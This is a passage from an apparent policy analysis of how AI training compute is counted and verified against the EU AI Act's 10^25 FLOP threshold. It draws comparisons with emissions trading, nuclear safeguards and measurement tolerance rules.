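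- recomputing activations, the intermediate results that chips sometimes delete to save memory and then calculate again.

The guidelines do not count operations spent recomputing activations, but the chips' counters do. If the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model recomputes all its activations, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The total is then 1.44 × 10^25 operations, of which the guidelines count 1.08 × 10^25. A developer that used the utilisation figure from the counters would overstate its legal total by a third.

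The rule on existing weights can matter even more. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a model by continuing to train Qwen3.5-397B. The team never had more than 368 NVIDIA B200 chips, and the final run took three weeks. At 40% utilisation and a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, which is NVIDIA's figure for the related GB200, the run used at most 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the original model took the 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP estimated above, more than 80% of the cumulative total comes from training that Thomson Reuters did not do. The company has no logs for that training and must rely on what the original developer published.

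Developers have a similar problem when they buy synthetic data or generate it through another company's online service. They know how many tokens they received, but often not how large the model was or how many drafts it discarded.

### One project under three sets of rules

People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what to count. Erben and colleagues propose counting an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This rule includes AlphaGo Zero's search, because the moves it produced were useful mainly for training that version of the program, but excludes producing text that any developer could reuse.

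*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count. Its first principle is to include all the money and compute the developer uses on the way to the final system. Two more exempt existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four would allow reasonable estimates, require auditable, itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

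Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the developer used its own 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. It had earlier trained this larger model on 15 trillion tokens. The developer also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experimental versions that it threw away.

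| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 10^24 | counts | counts | counts |
| Writing the synthetic text | 8 × 10^24 | counts if the text is private | does not count | counts |
| Training the larger model | 3.6 × 10^25 | does not count | does not count | counts |
| Discarded versions | 3 × 10^24 | does not count | does not count | counts |
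| Total | | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^25 |

The totals differ by a factor of almost nine, even though nobody miscounted. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that counted only the text it kept would report 6.8 × 10^24, less than half the correct figure. It would have to assume 24% utilisation when the true value was 50% to make an equally large error.

Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text because developers can pass such text from one project to another, like text written by people. They add that it's hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, and they don't want to treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

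The Commission followed the Act but exempted public data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. As the guidelines are worded, the developer in the example could apparently reduce its total from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24 by publishing its trillion tokens before training. Competitors could then use the data, which may be enough to deter it from publishing.

Casper and colleagues count more compute mainly because of distillation. A developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach smaller ones that stay below the threshold. They argue that the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to produce it. They supported counting teacher models and believed that the Commission's draft guidelines did so, but the final version exempts the teacher model's training.

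The case for the exemption is that nobody knows how much of a teacher's training ends up in its student. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into a share of the teacher's compute. If all of the teacher's compute counted and the 400-billion-parameter model helped to train 20 small models, each would be assigned 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold, however weak it was. But excluding all of it leaves the loophole open, so a regulator has to choose which error to accept.

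When a developer builds on an existing model, the Commission counts the compute used to train that model, even if its weights are public. Casper and colleagues would exempt open models, because anyone can use them and records of their training are often poor. But they would still count a model that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, the developer could publish a half-trained model and restart its count from zero.

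For merged models, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute used to train each one, counting any shared training once. But if a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, because the combination may be little more capable than its parts. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence of it.

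The rules also differ on whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it could discourage developers from doing it. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too. The Commission exempts safety tests but counts any training that changes the parameters, whatever its purpose.

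Erben and colleagues would save developers work by letting them leave small activities out of their detailed records, as long as these add up to less than 20% of the total and the regulator doesn't ask for them. They chose 20% because it roughly matches the disagreement that remains between the two formulas after averaging. But omissions always lower the recorded total, whereas measurement noise can raise or lower it. A developer that recorded 9 × 10^24 FLOP under this rule could have used up to 1.125 × 10^25. The Commission's annex contains no such allowance.

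The definition of "one operation" may also become a problem. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of very low-precision numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues would count the operations that the chips actually perform, and suggest that the six in 6PD could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. However, they derive this number from the energy that the method saves, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. Using 0.16 instead of six could reduce a count of 10^25 FLOP to less than 3 × 10^23.

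### How accurate are the published figures?

The best recent evidence on developers' own records comes from Pedersen and colleagues. For 608 training jobs that ran on H100 chips in August and September 2025, they compared the utilisation reported by the training software with a figure from the chips' activity counters. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% and 25.0%, but the two figures for the same job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the average utilisation. Because both figures use nearly the same running time and peak speed, most of the gap for each job comes from different counts of the operations the chips performed.

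The gap was smaller for large jobs, averaging 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, or 2% to 12% of the reported utilisation, in the groups that used 768 chips or more. The engineers also followed a training run on 6,144 newer chips for about 30 days, and the two figures agreed to within one percentage point on average.

Neither figure is exact. The counters include recomputed activations and the padding that chips add when the data does not fill a whole block, which usually comes to a few per cent. For another job, involving an image and video model, the reported figure was 26% while the counters showed 34%. That gap is too large for padding alone to explain and could be a sign of an undercount.

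A careful developer can therefore probably count its main training run to within about 10%, if it checks its software against the counters. The rest of the total is likely to be less certain. When NVIDIA's engineers reviewed the company's clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported utilisation. If AI developers keep similar records, they may have good figures for the main run but little more than chip-hours for synthetic data and small fine-tuning jobs.

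Outsiders have to estimate training compute from what developers publish. Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two formulas for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough detail for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The comparison would not reveal an error that affected both formulas, and it leaves out the more secretive developers.

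Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% range.

| Label | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | The developer published the total, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | Several details are missing, such as the number format |
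| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Second-hand reports, as for GPT-4 |

Epoch AI's "confident" group includes both totals published by developers and estimates that assume a utilisation rate, so many of its figures are probably much more accurate than the range suggests. Epoch AI set the ranges by judgement, not by testing its estimates against true values, which regulators do not have either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that a reported figure is accurate.

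*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a more recent reconstruction from public information, puts the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular open models at 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. Outsiders often have to estimate such emissions from compute. Some of the 40% margin comes from uncertainty about electricity. But independent errors should largely cancel in a sum over thousands of models unless a few very large ones dominate it, so the estimates may share assumptions that are wrong in the same direction.

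Errors don't cancel this way for a single model near the threshold. If Epoch AI's ranges are right, an outsider's "confident" estimate would have to be at least 3 × 10^25 for the outsider to be 95% sure that the model's true compute was above 10^25.

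## How do rules for emissions, nuclear material and product limits deal with measurement doubt?

Training compute is a physical quantity, and governments already regulate many physical quantities that nobody can measure exactly. The rules for carbon emissions, nuclear material and manufactured products differ in how they handle measurement doubt and in who bears the loss when a measurement is wrong.

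### Emissions trading: one limit for meters and another for mistakes

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, operators of power stations, factories and aircraft must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that they emit. A power station can measure the gas in its chimney, or it can calculate its emissions by multiplying the energy content of its fuel by an emission factor (tonnes of CO2 per unit of energy) and an oxidation factor (the share of the carbon that turned into CO2). As in the hardware-based formula for compute, a 2% error in one input causes a 2% error in the result.

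*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) limits how uncertain the inputs to emissions calculations may be. It expresses uncertainty as a 95% interval, so a meter with an uncertainty of ±2.5% should be within 2.5% of the true amount 19 times out of 20. The interval has to cover systematic errors, such as a scale that always reads low, as well as random ones. Most fuels have four accuracy tiers: ±7.5%, ±5%, ±2.5% and ±1.5%. Large installations need more accurate meters than small ones, and their reports get a stricter check.

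| Category | Average yearly emissions | Usual limit on uncertainty in the amount of a main fuel | Limit if the usual one is impractical or too expensive | Verifier's materiality level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 50,000 tonnes | varies by fuel | up to two tiers looser | 5% |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | ±1.5% | ±5% | 5% |
| C | over 500,000 tonnes | ±1.5% | ±2.5% | 2% |

The regulation also contains a formula for when a better meter is too expensive. Suppose a station emits 400,000 tonnes a year from one fuel and could replace a ±2.5% meter with a ±1.5% meter. The improvement is 1% of 400,000 tonnes, or 4,000 tonnes, and the regulation values each tonne at €80. The operator can therefore refuse because of cost only if the new meter would cost more than €320,000 a year, including depreciation.

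An accredited verifier, independent of both the operator and the authorities, then checks the annual report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) uses the financial auditor's terms "inherent risk", "control risk" and "reasonable assurance". But it fixes the materiality level itself, at 5% or 2% of reported emissions depending on the installation's category, rather than leaving the choice to the verifier. Anyone who knows the category therefore knows how large an error the verifier is looking for, whereas investors in most countries can't find this out about a company's auditor.

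The regulation limits meter uncertainty and mistakes separately, because its definition of a misstatement excludes permitted measurement uncertainty. Suppose the station reports 400,000 tonnes and its meter has an uncertainty of ±1.5%, or 6,000 tonnes. If the meter reads 1% low and nobody can tell, the station under-reports by about 4,000 tonnes but has made no misstatement. If an employee forgets to enter a fuel delivery that produced 3,000 tonnes, the error is smaller, but it is a misstatement. Once the verifier points it out, the operator has to correct it and hand over 3,000 more allowances, which would cost €240,000 at €80 each.

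The 5% level, here 20,000 tonnes, affects how thoroughly the verifier searches and what happens to errors that the operator fails to correct. The operator must still correct any known error, however small. This is stricter than a financial audit, where managers can leave an immaterial error in the accounts. Sample errors are also treated more strictly. An emissions verifier asks what caused the error, decides whether to take a larger sample, and determines which data the operator has to correct, rather than projecting the error and comparing the result with a limit.

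As under SAB 99, a misstatement below the percentage can still be material, because the definition also covers any misstatement that "could affect the treatment" of the report by the authority. If a compute law used the same wording, an error that moved a model below a threshold would be material, however small.

The emissions rules also have thresholds. An installation that emits 499,000 tonnes a year is in category B, with a materiality level of 24,950 tonnes. At 501,000 tonnes it is in category C, and the level is 10,020 tonnes. A 0.4% increase in emissions therefore cuts the tolerable error by 60%. The European Commission softens this effect by using average annual emissions over the previous multi-year trading period, so one year of high emissions is unlikely to change an installation's category. If emissions do pass the threshold, the authority can let the operator keep its existing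 monitoring plan, provided that emissions had not passed the threshold in the previous five years and will not do so again.

More importantly, the main obligation doesn't jump at the threshold. A station that emits one more tonne needs one more allowance, whether it is the 200,000th tonne or the 500,001st. An operator that crosses into category C faces a closer check and may need a better meter, whereas crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers the duties themselves.

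This proportionality also explains why the authorities can tolerate imperfect meters. If 100 stations each emit 400,000 tonnes with an independent uncertainty of ±6,000 tonnes, the uncertainty in their total is only ±60,000 tonnes, or 0.15%. Some stations pay a little too much and others a little too little. As with compute estimates, these errors cancel only in the total.

When data are missing, the emissions rules favour a cautious estimate over a neutral one. If an operator has lost some of its readings and could not get a substitute method approved in time, the verifier must check that the method it used does not underestimate emissions. This places the burden of the uncertainty on the operator, because it kept the records.

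When one installation pipes captured CO2 to another, both may measure the gas and get different results, just as two compute formulas can disagree. Suppose the sender measures 100,000 tonnes and the receiver 98,000, each with an independent uncertainty of ±2.5%. The uncertainty in the difference is about 3,500 tonnes, so meter error can explain the 2,000-tonne gap, and under the emissions rules both report the average of 99,000 tonnes. If the receiver measures 92,000 tonnes, meter error can't plausibly explain the gap, and the verifier must check that any adjustment is conservative and that the authority has approved it. Under this approach, a developer could average its two compute estimates only after showing that their known uncertainties explain the difference.

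Verifiers also look for omissions by checking the operator's report against records that the operator doesn't control. To check whether an airline has left out flights, they use air traffic data, including from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. They can compare a power station's fuel figures with invoices and delivery notes. They also have to visit sites to see whether the report covers every source of emissions. These requirements don't show how often verifiers miss errors in practice.

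### Nuclear material: when the tolerance is the size of a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It uses a fixed amount called the significant quantity, which is roughly enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. A percentage tolerance would make little sense, since 5% of the plutonium in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year would be 400 kg, or 50 significant quantities.

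Much of the material sits in cans, rods or other separate items, and the plant operator declares how much each contains. Inspectors measure a sample of the items, using this formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

Inspectors want to detect the removal of M kilograms of nuclear material from N items containing x kilograms each, and they accept a chance β of missing it. A diverter who empties whole items has to empty M/x of them to remove that amount. If inspectors select n of the N items at random, each emptied item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping selection, and the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^(M/x). Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives n = N(1 − β^(x/M)).

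Suppose a store contains 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all four, the IAEA formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5, so they measure 88 cans. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that this formula approximates an exact one. It assumes that each emptied can escapes selection independently of the others. The exact calculation gives 87 cans, one fewer than the approximation.

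The number of items that inspectors must check depends on how the same 400 kg is packed.

| Plutonium per item | Items in the store | Items a diverter must empty | Items inspectors must check | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 50 | 1 | 45 | 90% |
| 2 kg | 200 | 4 | 88 | 44% |
| 0.5 kg | 800 | 16 | 108 | 14% |
| 0.1 kg | 4,000 | 80 | 114 | 3% |

As the items get smaller, the sample size approaches 115, the same as monetary unit sampling would give at a 10% risk (2.3 × 400 / 8). The two methods use the same mathematics, except that the nuclear formula allows for the small number of large items. Inspectors have to check nearly all the items if a single one contains enough material for a bomb.

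The formula assumes that every item contains the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) observed in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally not quite true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a diverter who exploits this variation by emptying as few items as possible. If two of the 200 cans contain 4 kg each, the diverter can empty those two instead of four ordinary ones. A random sample of 88 cans would then miss the diversion 31% of the time instead of 10%. Inspectors can avoid this by checking the largest cans separately or by selecting cans with probability proportional to their declared contents, as monetary unit sampling does with invoices.

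A diverter could also obtain 8 kg by removing 40 g from each of the 200 cans. Any can the inspectors selected would then be short, but they would notice only if their instrument could detect a 2% shortage. Every can would pass a quick test that only shows whether it contains plutonium. Inspectors therefore use quick tests on many items and more sensitive ones on fewer.

### When measurement error is larger than the amount that matters

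Sampling works for separate items, but in some plants the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid or powder. Inspectors then rely on a balance for the whole plant, from which they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 530 kg. The material unaccounted for is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. All four figures contain measurement errors, so the balance will almost never be exactly zero, even if no plutonium is missing. The 20 kg therefore doesn't mean that anyone stole plutonium. The errors can also make the balance negative, so that the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

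Whether a difference of 20 kg is suspicious depends on the standard deviation of the balance, which describes how far measurement errors typically move it. If the standard deviation is 80 kg, or 1% of the plant's throughput, a 20 kg difference is ordinary. But the balance then provides very little evidence of whether 8 kg has been lost.

Suppose inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5% of years and assume that errors are normally distributed. They can raise an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If somebody takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody takes anything. The chance reaches 95% only when the loss is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same reliability would require a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the plant's throughput.

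A plant that handled only 80 kg a year would meet that standard even at 1%. Larger plants find it harder to meet because measurement error grows with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Careful accounting can't solve this by itself, and neither can punishing the operator for a nonzero balance.

More frequent balances help somewhat. If the plant draws up a balance every month, it handles about 667 kg in each period, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. The chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg within one month rises to about 33%. But with a 5% false-alarm rate each month, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 46%. A diverter can also spread the 8 kg over a year by taking 0.67 kg a month, which raises the monthly chance of an alarm only to about 6%. These figures are optimistic because they ignore errors in measuring the stock left in the plant at each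 month's end. If an instrument reads consistently low, its error accumulates from month to month instead of cancelling.

Inspectors therefore add evidence that doesn't depend on the balance. They put seals on containers and install cameras where material could leave. They can also keep staff at a large plant, use their own instruments, and check that its pipes match the design the operator declared. A camera may record someone removing a container that holds far less material than the error in the annual balance.

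The extra evidence also protects against false records. The operator supplies the figures for the balance, so a dishonest operator could make the difference zero by declaring a false closing stock. Inspectors would have to compare the declared amounts with their own measurements to discover this. In a large plant, they are more likely to catch the removal of whole items, if they measure enough items, than a loss small enough to look like measurement error.

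### Product limits: where to put the margin

Unlike a nuclear material balance, which can lead to further investigation, a product test usually has to end in a pass or a fail. The main guide to such tests is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It assumes that the tester has corrected known systematic errors and can express the remaining uncertainty as a probability distribution. The tester then needs a decision rule that specifies which measured values pass.

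Suppose a law limits mercury in factory waste water to 10 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory measures it with a standard uncertainty, u, of 0.5 micrograms per litre. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value lies within about 2u, or 1 microgram per litre, of the measured value 95% of the time. Metrologists call 2u the expanded uncertainty, U.

Under simple acceptance, the factory passes if the measured value is at or below the legal limit. The rule ignores uncertainty in each case, so the two sides share the risk. If the measured value is exactly 10, there is a 50% chance that the true value is over the limit. To keep wrong decisions rare, the parties usually agree on a maximum uncertainty for the test. For example, inspectors who check measuring instruments have used simple acceptance on condition that the uncertainty of the check is at most a third of the instrument's permitted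 error. If a shop scale is allowed to be wrong by 6 g, the inspector must be able to measure its error to within 2 g.

Guarded acceptance puts a margin on the legal side of the limit. The acceptance limit A is

A = T − w, with w = r × U

where T is the legal limit, w is the width of the guard band, and r is a multiplier that sets how cautious the rule is. A common choice is r = 1, which makes the acceptance limit 10 − 1 = 9. The chance that a factory that passes is really over the limit is then at most 2.3%, and it reaches that figure only when the measured value is exactly 9.

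Guarded rejection puts the margin above the limit, so the factory fails only if the measured value is above T + w, or 11. A failure is then strong evidence that the factory has broken the law, but a pass is weak evidence of compliance.

| Measured value | Chance that the true value is above 10 | Guarded acceptance | Simple acceptance | Guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 0.8% | pass | pass | pass |
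| 9.6 | 21% | fail | pass | pass |
| 10.4 | 79% | fail | fail | pass |
| 11.2 | 99% | fail | fail | fail |

The OIML guide uses "consumer's risk" for the chance of passing something that breaks the limit, and "producer's risk" for the chance of failing something that meets it. Here a regulator takes the consumer's place. For a given measurement, reducing one risk increases the other. A guarded acceptance test would fail a compliant factory with a true level of 9.2 about 66% of the time, and a guarded rejection test would pass a non-compliant factory with a true level of 10.8 equally often.

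Better measurement reduces both risks. If the laboratory halves its standard uncertainty to 0.25, the guard band shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the factory can pass at 9.5 instead of 9.0. The factory can compare the cost of a more accurate test with the cost of removing another half microgram of mercury.

The overall number of wrong decisions also depends on how many factories are near the limit. If nearly all factories discharge less than 5 micrograms, even a rough test will classify most of them correctly. This doesn't reduce the risk of misclassifying a factory at 9.8 micrograms, which depends on that factory's distance from the limit and the quality of its test.

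### Deducting a tolerance before imposing a penalty

Speed enforcement is a familiar use of guarded rejection. The OIML guide takes a road with a limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. It asks how fast the reading has to be before the police can be at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. For a normal distribution this requires a reading 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit:

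v = 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

The police therefore issue a ticket only for readings of 107 km/h or more. They can get the same result by subtracting 7 km/h from the reading and comparing the remainder with the limit.

Driving at 104 km/h is still illegal despite the margin, but the driver will usually avoid a ticket because the radar would show 107 km/h or more only about 7% of the time. A driver at exactly 100 km/h would get a wrongful ticket about once in 4,000 measurements. The public accepts that some speeding goes unpunished so that very few innocent drivers are punished.

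The guide's example of nandrolone, a growth hormone banned in farm animals, uses a lower standard of proof. The hormone occurs naturally in some animals, so the law sets a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of banning every trace. A laboratory tests ten prepared samples and gets a standard deviation of 0.20. To be 95% sure that a sample exceeds the threshold, the laboratory needs a margin of 1.83 × 0.20, or 0.37, so it treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above. The factor of 1.83 is larger than the usual 1.645 because ten samples give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary.

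The laboratory can accept 95% certainty because a suspect sample leads to a second test, not directly to a penalty. If the police only wanted to decide which cars to measure again, 95% certainty would let them act from about 103 km/h. A regulator can use a small margin for asking questions and a larger one for imposing fines without changing the legal limit.

### Who bears the doubt, and why

The rule depends largely on what each side is trying to prove. To penalise a driver, the police must show that the driver broke the law, so measurement doubt counts against the police. A manufacturer who wants to show that a part meets its specification is asking the customer to rely on it. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for manufactured parts, therefore uses guarded acceptance by default, and the manufacturer bears the doubt. The manufacturer also controls the production process and can aim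 further inside the limit.

In emissions trading, the operator and the public share the risk that an approved meter is wrong, because the operator pays according to the reading and the error can go either way. This is close to simple acceptance with a maximum uncertainty. The operator alone bears the risk from missing records, because it was responsible for keeping them.

Nuclear inspectors can't demand proof that nothing is missing, because no large plant could provide it. They also can't treat every shortage as a diversion without accusing innocent countries. This leaves other countries with the risk that a diversion goes unnoticed. To reduce that risk, operators have to accept cameras, seals and visits even when their own accounts give no reason for them.

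The party that loses out when a measurement is uncertain has a reason to pay for a better one, while the other party may gain from a worse one. This does little harm in speed enforcement, where the police own the radar. If drivers reported their own speeds and could deduct whatever uncertainty they claimed, they would benefit from using the least accurate speedometer. The emissions rules avoid this problem by setting the maximum uncertainty in advance and having the verifier check the evidence that the limit is met.

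## How much error should be tolerated in a compute claim close to the threshold?

The European Commission already lets a provider estimate training compute by any method that, in the provider's "best judgement", is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures may be hard to get, for example when a provider makes its estimate before training is complete. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

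### What the 30% margin leaves open

The margin applies to the total, so individual parts can be much less accurate. Suppose the main training run makes up 80% of a developer's reported total and its figure is accurate to within 5%. The figure for the other 20%, perhaps for generating synthetic data, could then be wrong by 130% without taking the total outside the margin.

The margin also depends on how accurate the provider believes its method is. A provider that honestly thought its method was accurate to within 30% has followed the guidelines even if the true figure turns out to be 50% higher than its estimate.

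But the margin doesn't protect a provider whose model is over the threshold. If a provider estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, the estimate is within 30%, but the model exceeds the AI Act's threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider that fails to notify the Commission has the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model met the condition, and the Commission may fine it. The guidelines don't describe an estimate within the margin as a defence, though good faith would presumably affect the size of a fine.

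The Commission also gives no confidence level, so the 30% could be a limit that the error never exceeds, a range that contains the true value 19 times out of 20, or the size of a typical error. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI regulation generally, where no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to verify compliance.

The guidelines also don't say whether uncertainty in an estimate should count for or against the provider. They tell a provider to notify if its estimated value meets the threshold and to keep monitoring if it doesn't, which resembles simple acceptance. But they also say that a provider may have to notify once it can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. An estimate slightly below 10^25 might satisfy that test.

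### Which claims are in doubt

If a claim is accurate to within 30%, the true value is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the claim. A claim between 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3) and 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7) could therefore be within tolerance and still put the model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

How likely this is depends on the missing confidence level. If the margin is a 95% interval and the errors are normally distributed, 30% equals 1.96 standard deviations. One standard deviation is then 15.3% of the claim, or 1.38 × 10^24 for a claim of 9 × 10^24. The threshold is 10^24 away, which is 0.73 standard deviations, so there is about a 23% chance that the model is really above it. To reduce the chance to 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations away:

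largest claim = 10^25 / (1 + 1.645 × 0.153) ≈ 8.0 × 10^24

| Meaning of the 30% margin | Chance that a claim of 9 × 10^24 is really above 10^25 | Largest claim with at most a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations (99.7%) | 13% | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 95% interval | 23% | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Absolute limit, all values inside it equally likely | 31% | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| One standard deviation (68%) | 36% | 6.7 × 10^24 |

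These figures assume that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and that nobody knows anything else about the model's compute. The first assumption is doubtful because a developer can choose its method. Suppose the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 and a developer has two independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 15.3%. One estimate alone would be below the threshold about 28% of the time, but the lower of the two would be about 48% of the time. A developer that reported the lower figure because it was lower wouldn't be using its best judgement, but outsiders wouldn't know the other estimate existed.

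Reporting both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would make it harder to understate compute. They would treat an implausibly large gap between the two, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of non-compliance. They have reason to be cautious, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a test this loose would never catch a developer that understated its total by 10%.

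Many developers can show that even the highest possible figure is below the threshold, so they don't need an accurate estimate. Chen and colleagues calculated about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Thomson Reuters' larger model, using utilisation measured during the training of a smaller one. Assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have given less than half as much, an error far outside the Commission's margin. But even at 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, the chips would have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the roughly 3.1 × 10^24 estimated earlier for the base model still leaves the total well below 10^25. Such a ceiling covers errors in utilisation, but not chips or activities that the developer leaves out.

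### What developers report, and when

The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, and two is also the minimum in a documentation form reproduced in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Training compute of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold but rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is not "greater than" 10^25, so the provider should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

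The second figure also suggests more accuracy than a 30% margin allows. With that margin, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 means the true value could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25. In their study of training emissions, Wang and colleagues give totals to at most two significant figures and uncertainties to one. A provider that followed this convention would report (1.2 ± 0.4) × 10^25, and an official could see at once that the model might be below the threshold. The Commission's list of what a notification should cover doesn't mention a range.

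The Commission expects the first estimate before the large training run begins. An estimate above 10^25 starts the two-week period for notification. If the estimate is lower, the provider must monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

A short extension to a training run can take a model over the threshold. Ten thousand H100 chips at 50% utilisation perform about 4.3 × 10^23 operations a day. A developer that plans to train for 22 days expects a total of 9.4 × 10^24 operations and has no reason to notify unless it allows for uncertainty. If it decides during the run to train for two more days, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts once it knows that the run will cross the threshold.

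Compute used for later updates also counts, because the Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model. If the developer releases its model at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and each update uses 10^23 FLOP, the seventh update takes it over the threshold. A provider therefore can't rely on a single estimate at release, even a good one.

Erben and colleagues describe how the uncertainty shrinks as training approaches. Three to twelve months before the run, a developer knows roughly how large the model will be and how many chips it can get. Two to six weeks before, it has results from small-scale experiments. When it commits the chips, a few days to four weeks before the start, it can estimate total compute with high confidence. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification at that point, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final.

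They also suggest that the first notification include the shortest and longest training times the developer is considering. For the 10,000 chips above, a plan of 20 to 25 days would give a range of 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then know, before the developer had used most of the compute, that the model might exceed the threshold.

The Commission allows the same 30% error after training as before it, although its main example of why providers need the margin applies only until the run ends. If a careful developer can count its compute to within 10%, as the evidence on large runs suggests, the uncertain range shrinks to between 9.1 × 10^24 and 1.11 × 10^25. If about 15 models a year fall in the factor-of-ten band around the threshold, as estimated earlier, this would reduce doubtful cases from about four a year to a little over one. A 10% limit for finished models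 would therefore help more than any refinement of the decision rule, but it may be too strict for developers that bought much of their synthetic data.

### When the threshold is a third of someone else's figure

A company that modifies another developer's model has to compare the compute it used with a third of the compute used to train the original, and both figures are uncertain. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat these companies equally, because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model.

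If both figures have independent errors of 30%, their ratio has an error of about √(0.30² + 0.30²), or 42%. An estimated ratio between about 0.23 and 0.58 could therefore be on the wrong side of one-third. If the modifier estimates a ratio of 0.30 and both margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio has about a 31% chance of being above one-third. If the two errors reach 30% in opposite directions, the true ratio could be 86% higher than the estimate.

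Even 30% may be optimistic for the original model if its developer published little. Wang and colleagues expect errors of 5% to 15% in training emissions when they have good compute data, but 90% to 150% when they have to infer both the compute and the hardware. Their figures include uncertainty about electricity, so the error for compute alone should be smaller. A modifier can't compensate by measuring its own work more carefully. If the original figure is uncertain by 60%, cutting the modifier's own error from 30% to 10% only reduces the error in the ratio from 67% to 61%.

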